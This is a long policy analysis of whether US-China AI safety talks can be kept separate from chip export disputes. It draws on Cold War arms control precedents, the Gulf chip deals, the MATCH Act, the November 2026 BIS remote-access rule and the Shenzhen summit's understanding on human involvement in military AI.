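On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. There was no second round. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that on 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" on further talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. According to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024), the ministry complained that the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere".

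Taiwan is a weaker explanation for China's suspension of nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 than it was for the break in 2022. The United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, and nothing in July 2024 compared with Pelosi's visit. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists also doubts the official reason and points to the disappointing results of earlier meetings between officials and between independent experts. The American government accused China of following Russia, which had already refused to discuss nuclear limits with Washington because of the war in Ukraine.

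The size of the two arsenals suggests another motive. China had roughly 500 nuclear warheads in 2024 and was building more, while the American military had about 3,700. Limits agreed then could have kept China in its weaker position, much as a pause in AI development might, and talks could have revealed how fast China was adding warheads.

Some nuclear cooperation continued despite the suspension. In September 2024 China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, and two months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Neither step limited China's arsenal or opened it to inspection.

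Relations began to thaw visibly only in the autumn of 2026, when the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Trump pressed for talks on nuclear reductions in Shenzhen that November, though Höller rated the prospects as low (*Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026). Within days, Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its own arsenal (Abdalla, *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision*, 2026). The next step is a discussion of nuclear risks that also includes Russia (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The break has therefore lasted about two years, or longer if it ends only with a second formal round between the two countries.

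### Milling machines and missiles

For most of the Cold War, the United States kept technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating with it about nuclear weapons. It controlled the technology through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work around 1950 and had 16 members by the 1980s. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on a list of goods to control, and each enforced the list in its own way, as The Christian Science Monitor explained in 1988. While CoCom was operating, American and Soviet leaders signed every major agreement limiting their strategic arsenals, from SALT I in 1972 to START in 1991.

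The worst known breach of the controls became public in 1987. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that in 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines that could shape submarine propellers up to 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and so harder to find. CoCom's rules banned selling the Soviet Union machines that could cut along three or more axes at once. These had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they were a simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls under a similar pretence. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines in 1983.

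Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. Washington was angry, and one member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. But on 18 September 1987 the White House opposed bills to punish the two companies and urged its allies to tighten their own controls (Reagan Library, 1987). The same day, President Ronald Reagan announced an agreement in principle on the INF treaty, which would ban American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (Reagan Library, 1987).

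Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty in December, and the two countries later destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Meanwhile, the technology controls became stricter. Multinational Monitor (1987) wrote that the Toshiba affair had set back Americans who wanted to relax them. The following year, Congress imposed sanctions on the companies despite the White House's objections.

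The affair never threatened the treaty, partly because Americans directed most of their anger at Japan and Norway. The Soviet Union had gained from the breach, so it had no reason to walk out. It had also lived under CoCom's restrictions for almost forty years, so stricter enforcement changed little for Moscow. Both leaders also wanted to eliminate the missiles.

A demand made within the arms talks had come much closer to preventing the treaty. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but only as part of a package that would also confine research on Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to the laboratory. Reagan refused. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he complained that the package was aimed at "killing" the programme. According to the History.com article *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons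 treaty*, Gorbachev proposed in February 1987 that medium-range missiles be "singled out from the package". The two leaders signed the treaty a little over nine months later.

This case resembles the choice over chips and AI safety more closely than the milling machine case does. Gorbachev had asked for limits on an American technology in return for an agreement both governments wanted. When Reagan refused the limits, Gorbachev accepted the agreement without them because it was still worth having.

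### Nixon's linkage and the fate of SALT II

President Richard Nixon took the opposite approach when he came to office in 1969. In *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird*, Nixon (1969) wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". The previous administration had tried to keep agreements with Moscow separate from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges but wrong for the "crucial issues". He feared that Soviet leaders would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while causing trouble elsewhere. He therefore believed the timing of talks on strategic weapons should depend partly on progress in the Middle East and Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, made the same argument to reporters two days later.

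The policy was less strict than it sounded. About two weeks after the letter, Nixon told leaders of Congress that progress on one subject was not "a condition" of progress on the other. The arms talks opened that November, even though there was no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East.

In the spring of 1972, Nixon was due in Moscow to sign SALT I, and North Vietnam had launched a large offensive with mostly Soviet weapons. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, believed that the pressure for a successful summit would hold Nixon back from major military action. But Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the summit, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev received him anyway. Each government had hoped to use the other's interest in an arms deal to influence the war, but this linkage achieved little for either.

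SALT II, by contrast, stalled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, and it would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet troops invaded that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. He still thought ratification was in the American interest but considered it "inappropriate at this time", according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980).

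The next day, *Address by President Carter to the Nation* listed the treaty alongside a halt to licences for high technology, a partial grain embargo and cuts in Soviet fishing rights. An editors' note to the speech quotes a memorandum in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, proposed telling the public that the treaty mattered "irrespective of the tone of our relationship" with Moscow while keeping it from a vote. Carter's officials therefore abandoned separation in practice while still defending the principle, largely because they lacked the votes. Many senators had opposed SALT II before the invasion. The INF treaty, by comparison, passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5.

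The delay in ratifying SALT II became permanent when Carter lost the 1980 election. In a farewell report, *United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Message to the Congress* (American Presidency Project), he warned that talks on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and troops in Europe probably also depended on resolving SALT II. Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 after farmers campaigned against it, but the treaty had no similar lobby.

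Yet both countries continued to observe most of the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Carter and Brezhnev each promised to comply as long as the other did, and that Reagan made a similar promise in 1982. As a candidate, Reagan had demanded that the United States stop observing the treaty until Soviet troops left Afghanistan, according to a note to *Statement by Ronald Reagan*. As president, he observed it for more than five years while the troops were still there, then abandoned it in May 1986, mainly because of what he considered Soviet violations.

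The informal arrangement was easy to keep, but it mostly preserved restraint that required little sacrifice from either side. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and American forces were already below the ceiling, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* notes. The Soviet Union never made the cut of about 270 missiles and bombers that the treaty would have required had it entered into force.

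### When separation held

| Talks | Kept apart from | Shock | What happened | Length of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China climate talks | Trade, technology, human rights and Taiwan | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China suspended them; the envoys stayed in touch | Just over three months |
| US-China nuclear talks | Taiwan | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China refused a second round | About two years or more |
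| SALT I | Nothing, under Nixon's linkage policy | Mining of North Vietnam's harbours, May 1972 | The leaders signed on schedule | None |
| SALT II | Soviet conduct elsewhere | Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | The Senate never voted; both countries kept most limits until 1986 | Permanent |
| INF treaty | CoCom's technology controls | Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, 1987 | The leaders signed in December | None |

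Each government's interest in a result predicts these outcomes better than its declared policy does. Nixon said he would link arms control to other disputes, yet he signed SALT I in the middle of a war with a Soviet ally. China suspended Kerry's talks for three months over a visit he had nothing to do with, although he had declared them separate from other disputes. The talks that suffered most were weak before the shock, since China had shown little interest in a second round of nuclear talks and SALT II was short of votes. An AI channel is therefore safest if both governments want what it produces.

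Whether cooperation broke down also depended on the kind of shock. Events in Taiwan and Afghanistan interrupted it, but new or stricter technology controls did not, either in 1987 or in October 2022. China's leaders treat Taiwan as part of their own country, so continuing to cooperate as usual after Pelosi's visit would have looked like accepting it. They can respond to a technology control with one of their own without suspending other talks.

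Governments also found it easier to withhold a new public act than to stop an existing practice. Carter could not ask senators to ratify SALT II in the weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but he could quietly keep to the treaty's limits. China refused to meet for nuclear talks but still gave notice of a missile test. This suggests that an incident line run daily by duty officers is more likely to survive a dispute than a dialogue that needs ministers to agree to each meeting. It also helps to have officials who can keep talking when the formal channel closes, as Kerry and Xie did. Bessent and He have met often enough since May 2025 to play a similar role.

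### Where the comparisons fail

The Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers, while CoCom controlled machine tools, computers and other goods that might help the Soviet Union build weapons. Inspectors could therefore check the INF treaty without counting machine tools. An AI agreement that limited training would require inspectors to count the same chips that the United States restricts. The INF precedent supports keeping an incident line separate from the chip dispute, but it gives little reason to think that a limit on AI development could be kept separate too.

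Climate is a slightly closer parallel to chips and AI. Solar panels were both a means of cutting emissions and a subject of the trade dispute, and in June 2022 the United States began enforcing a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, which affected many solar panels. The law did not end the climate talks. But the envoys did not need to settle who could buy solar panels before discussing emissions.

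CoCom was also an old and fairly stable system, and the Soviet Union had never been a large customer for Western technology. American chip controls have changed almost every year since 2022, and each change gives Beijing something new to react to. China can also retaliate through trade in a way that the Soviet Union couldn't. In 2025, its export restrictions left some car makers without magnets. This leverage could protect the AI talks, since Chinese officials have better ways to retaliate than cancelling a meeting, but it could also make the trade dispute so bitter that it disrupts every meeting.

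Both breaks with China were over Taiwan, so they suggest how Beijing might treat the AI channel in a crisis over the island, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a severe new chip rule. A Taiwan crisis would also threaten the supply of AI chips, so it could disrupt both channels at once, however carefully officials had separated them.

A break in talks would also do more harm in AI than it did in climate policy. Emissions build up over decades, so three months without talks made little difference to them. If an AI incident line went unanswered for three months, the kind of accident the two governments had set it up to handle could happen during that time.

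## Deals with other countries that join chips and AI

American officials try to keep chips out of their AI talks with China, but they often negotiate both together with friendly governments. A partner gets advanced chips and contracts with American AI companies. In return, it promises to keep the chips away from China and often to invest in the United States. The "AI cooperation" in these deals is usually about business, research and standards, and much less about the accidents and attacks that American and Chinese officials discuss.

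### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money, cheap energy and a plan to become an AI power, but it can't make advanced chips. Since October 2023, most American exporters have needed a licence to send such chips there. American officials were suspicious of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the country's AI plans, because it used Huawei equipment. G42 promised to remove the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company, backed by an assurance agreement that the American and UAE governments helped to shape. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

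The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt data centre campus that the two governments agreed on when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 would build and run it with American companies, starting with 1 gigawatt. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and better checks on customers. The computing power would go only to large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

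The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that the full 5GW AI campus agreed on by the US and the UAE could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is more than three times the roughly 750,000 H200s, a less capable chip, that Washington had reportedly cleared for about ten Chinese companies by May 2026. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the official statements didn't name the chips. Reuters had reported that a draft deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

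The UAE also promised to invest in the United States. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) pairs the campus with an Emirati programme of investment in American digital infrastructure, which both governments would facilitate. The White House said the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. The embassy now puts the total pledge to the United States at $1.4 trillion. But the Emirates had announced that figure two months before the chip agreement, so the pledge can't all have been made in return for the chips.

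The Commerce Department then issued licences in stages, beginning with American companies' data centres in the UAE. On 19 November 2025 it approved the first sales to G42 itself. Under the terms in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 can buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, at most a few per cent of what the finished campus could hold. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, got the same allowance, and both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sales as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

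On 10 July 2026 BIS went further and dropped the licence requirement for a list of buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the details:

| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
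| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed |

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again to keep their access to chips. Becoming a U.S. company would bring G42 further under American law, and the deadline gives the U.S. government leverage after the first chips have arrived.

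The rule also mentions Emirati investment and the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation in the conflict with Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The bargain therefore covers much more than chips and AI, and the UAE might have received less generous terms without the conflict.

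Deliveries have been slower than the announcements. The embassy says that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, a year after Trump's visit, but does not say how many. It expects the first 500 megawatts of the campus to come online in 2026. By Heim's ratio, that could power about 250,000 B200s, roughly seven times G42's allowance of November 2025. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in October that the conflict had not changed its plans in the region.

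American officials can see far more of what happens to these chips than they can in China. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 is testing a system that would let American partners monitor the use of its chips in real time. According to the embassy, the system tracks every workload cryptographically and checks that no unauthorised company has access. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it as a "voluntary framework". But the system is still a pilot, and the embassy has an interest in describing it favourably. Like similar checks, it would miss any chips left out of the system.

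### Allies that can already buy the chips

Britain, Japan and South Korea signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with the United States in September and October 2025. Unlike the UAE, they didn't need to bargain for chips. BIS enforces its licence requirement for advanced chips only in certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters in places such as China, so ordinary buyers in Britain, Japan and South Korea can order from Nvidia without a US licence. Nvidia announced large projects around the same time, including more than 260,000 chips for South Korea, but those are commercial arrangements.

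The AI clauses in the three deals mostly cover research and standards. Each deal pairs CAISI, the American model-testing office, with its counterpart in the partner country to work on ways to measure and test AI models. The Japanese and South Korean deals also promote exports of complete AI systems, from hardware to applications, and call for stronger enforcement of rules that protect sensitive technology. None of the three deals creates legal obligations.

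The British deal also shows how linking AI cooperation to other issues can delay it, even between allies. The deal's text made it conditional on progress towards a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended it over trade disputes, including those about Britain's digital services tax and food standards, which have little to do with testing AI models. The two countries' testing institutes had agreed in April 2024 to work together, well before the deal, so the suspension probably did less damage.

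### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished models. Japan signed a statement of support the day before the first summit. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the statement with the group's declaration in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

The declaration covers chips in two ways. Members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. On AI itself, they support a "trusted ecosystem" of developers and vendors. The text has no deadlines, quantities or penalties, and doesn't mention AI accidents or dangerous capabilities.

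The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain as the first partners to sign Pax Silica. The UAE joined in January 2026. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its second summit in June. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still considers it promising.

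At the June summit, 35 economies also signed a statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This is cooperation on AI policy, but it favours growth over the kind of limits that Mallaby and others want to negotiate with China.

In November ten governments, including those of the United States, Japan, India, Britain and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, says the declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands,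 home of the most important maker of chip equipment, did not sign.

| Agreement | Chips | AI research and standards | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2025–26 | Sales without a licence to listed buyers | Responsible AI standards in the Microsoft–G42 agreement | American export rules and the companies' own agreement |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain | A separate AI partnership | Licence conditions |
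| Britain, September 2025 | No licences needed | Joint research and work on testing | Nothing; the US suspended the deal in December 2025 |
| Japan and South Korea, October 2025 | Joint promotion of AI exports; stronger enforcement | Joint research and work on testing | Nothing |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Access for trusted partners; cooperation on enforcement | A trusted group of developers | Nothing |
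| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection against unauthorised transfer | Protection against misuse | Nothing beyond working groups |

### The Netherlands and Japan

The United States makes a harder request of the countries that make chip equipment, asking them to give up sales to China. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more equipment. Japan added 23 types to its control list that July, and in September the Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines. Deep ultraviolet is an older technology, but factories can use it to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several steps. Asia Times (2026) describes the limits on ASML as American bans, although the Dutch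 government formally imposed most of them.

That formality has mattered to the Netherlands and Japan. When BIS extended its authority over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had comparable controls of their own. They kept the right to decide on most licences in return for restricting their companies.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would remove much of that discretion. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced it in April 2026. The act calls on allies to match American restrictions, which would mean banning the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in countries such as China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). It would cover older machines that ASML can still sell. The servicing ban could be the harsher part, because these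 machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, and without them the equipment that Chinese factories bought years ago would gradually become less useful.

The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that ASML could lose €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China, about 15 to 21 per cent of its total sales in 2025, but thought the company could sell most of the machines elsewhere. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion is at risk.

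The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, and in early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised". The act is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December. Dutch Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma flew to Washington the same day to argue against the MATCH Act. ASML's near-monopoly should strengthen the Dutch negotiating position, but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining power.

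China has retaliated against the Netherlands for siding with Washington. It announced export controls on gallium and germanium in July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on ASML's machines. The two countries had a larger clash in 2025 over Nexperia, a Dutch company whose simple chips car makers use in huge numbers. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the American Entity List.

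On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took powers to block major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's management would move technology and production to China. It denied acting for Washington, but court records showed that American officials had told the government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

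China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70 per cent of its chips. Car makers in several countries warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. The United States and China then eased the dispute through the Busan truce, without the Netherlands, although much of the harm had fallen on it. China undertook to let the exports resume, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

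### What China offers

China also courts third countries, but it offers them AI models and training instead of advanced chips, of which it has few to spare. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where China launched its AI cooperation organisation, Xi presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries (Quartz, 2026). He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, a remark listeners took as a reference to American chip controls.

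China's offer is attractive because a government can download a Chinese model without getting a licence or letting anyone inspect its data centres. China benefits indirectly, as Fudan University notes that the software tools and cloud services around Chinese models may spread along with them. But Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models, Quartz reports. If they impose limits, China will have less to offer, and its criticism of American restrictions will be less convincing.

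Countries don't necessarily have to choose between American and Chinese technology. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems, one with each, according to Techkoll. It is also one of the five countries for which BIS tightened its licence rules in November 2026. If the United States demands too much in exchange for chips, governments in Malaysia's position can move more of their work to Chinese models, although they will still need hardware to run them.

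### Why the combination works with partners

The UAE deal works because both governments gain from the chips themselves. Abu Dhabi wants American hardware badly enough to accept foreign oversight, and the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the country is "not hedging". The United States gets investment and customers for its companies, and the chips don't strengthen China as long as the safeguards work. In terms of the linkage theory described earlier, the deal joins two exchanges that each side already values, so neither needs compensation for a serious loss.

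China's position differs from the UAE's. Beijing has been limiting purchases of the H200, and Chinese officials said they feared that the H20 contained the kind of tracking G42 volunteered for. American officials also see China's computing power as a danger in itself, whereas their main worry about chips in the UAE is that they might end up in China.

An alliance with the United States doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. The Netherlands is an ally and isn't a target of these controls, but it is resisting the MATCH Act because the Dutch would lose sales and independence and get little in return. If even an ally objects to such terms, China is unlikely to accept restrictions on its AI industry unless it gets something it values highly.

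Negotiators could still borrow some methods from the Gulf deals, such as reporting requirements and permissions that expire, to reduce the risk to the United States in a chips-for-safety deal. Engineers may also learn from G42's pilot whether operators can prove how they use their chips without revealing too much about their customers.

The Gulf deals provide almost no evidence that a country would restrain its AI development in exchange for chips. The UAE agreed to protect American technology, but nothing in the published terms requires it to delay a dangerous model or keep the model's weights private. A deal with China would have to secure such promises from a country that has its own frontier developers. The agreements with partners also make that deal a little harder to reach, because one of the main purposes of their safeguards is to keep the chips away from Chinese companies.

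## What happened in 2026 when both channels moved at once

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the two governments took a small step on AI at each meeting. The chip dispute was fairly quiet around the Beijing and Washington summits. But three days before the Shenzhen summit, BIS filed a broad new rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Shenzhen is therefore the best test so far of whether the AI channel can continue while the chip dispute worsens.

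| Summit | Chips | AI | Who announced the AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Greer said chip controls were not discussed; H200 deliveries were stalled | An agreement to hold official AI talks | China's Foreign Ministry formally; Bessent in an interview |
| Washington, September | Lutnick expected no talk of chip controls | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, in closely matching texts |
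| Shenzhen, November | BIS filed its remote-access rule three days earlier, and it took effect on the day | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | Trump and Bessent only |

### Two quieter summits

In May neither president had much reason to argue about chips. Washington had already cleared H200 sales and Beijing was holding them up, so a Chinese demand for easier access would have been hard to explain. Greer's remark is weak evidence of how China behaves under pressure, because China faced little new pressure at the time.

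About two weeks later, BIS (2026) issued its guidance on sales to Chinese companies abroad. The AI talks then missed the date Bessent had set. No published source links the delay to the guidance, and officials had also taken six months to arrange the 2024 Geneva meeting.

Lutnick's remark in September was only a forecast, but it fits the rest of the record. Greer had kept chip controls out of the New York talks, and neither government's text on the AI dialogue mentions them. The quarrel over distillation had strained relations earlier that month, but an accusation harms a company much less than losing its chips, so September was only a mild test of whether the two agendas can be pursued separately.

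Trump expected the summit to produce no AI guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

### What the rule of 16 November requires

BIS filed the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

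American export controls apply mainly to things that cross a border or change hands, so they largely did not cover chips rented over the internet. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS instead used its existing powers to control the chips that a data centre would rent out.

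An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, the measure BIS also used in its H200 rule.

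That equals about 760 H200s, which by the earlier estimate would need more than ten years to train a model at California's frontier threshold. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer. A Chinese developer would need about 40 such data centres to match the 30,000 H200s in the earlier example. If the operators linked them closely enough to train one model, BIS would count them as a single data centre.

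The rule will probably hinder Chinese training abroad more than inference (running finished models). At eight H200s for each copy of a trillion-parameter model, 760 chips could run 95 copies, and a company could spread its users across many unconnected sites.

The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence for the new use. Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't remove the requirement. American rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a little American technology, but BIS allows no such exemption here.

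According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption should spare some of the overseas computing of companies like ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

In May, BIS let data centres keep using chips they had received without a required licence. In November, it told data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening operators' future orders because it can't easily take back chips that are already running in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may dispute them.

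A separate licence requirement covers most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. It applies to all buyers except those headquartered in the United States, which are subject to monthly reports instead. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping data centres in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. BIS also warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and listed import restrictions among the possible penalties.

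The rule also tightens checks on chip making. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is meant for a data centre, and therefore needs a licence, unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is not on BIS's approved or authorised lists, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order processors from a foreign factory through a design firm in a country such as Singapore.

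In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which nobody had enforced. BIS thus tightened control of chips while removing an export classification for model weights.

Several of the rule's deadlines fall close to diplomatic ones.

| Date | Remote-access rule | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files it | Trump leaves for Asia |
| 19 November | It takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
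| Mid-December | | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |
| About 19 December | Grace period ends for some shipments already on their way | |
| 10 January 2027 | | The trade truce expires, with the pauses in the Affiliates Rule and China's rare earth controls |
| 19 January | Public comments close | |
| 17 February | Existing data centres need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers | |

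New shipments need licences at once, but Chinese companies can keep using most of what they already rent until February. By then the presidents should have met again, and the truce will have expired or been extended again. Beijing therefore has time to seek changes before the rule does most of its damage, and less reason to retaliate immediately.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule and said that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Three days later, Trump called Xi "my friend" in Shenzhen.

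### The understandings in Shenzhen

The two presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence, that both were strongly interested in it, and that they thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. They had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This account comes second-hand from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), so Trump's exact words are less certain than their general sense.

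Even so, Trump's position had shifted slightly since September, when he wanted no new guardrails. But on the same day he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. The two statements are consistent if the guardrails apply to armed forces and government warnings but not to AI companies.

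Bessent's description the next day points in that direction. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne quotes him describing the understanding in two ways, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

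These descriptions have different consequences. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The two navies would have to change how they use those guns if the understanding covers every military decision, but probably not if it covers only major operations. Each government would decide for itself what counts as major.

"Involved" is also a loose word. In Lima, Biden and Xi spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer with one minute to approve several hundred targets chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than the Lima statement but seems to require less human control.

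### What the Chinese side published

The Chinese readout, the official summary of the meeting, doesn't mention any understanding on military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This general appeal sounds similar to Bessent's account but doesn't refer to weapons.

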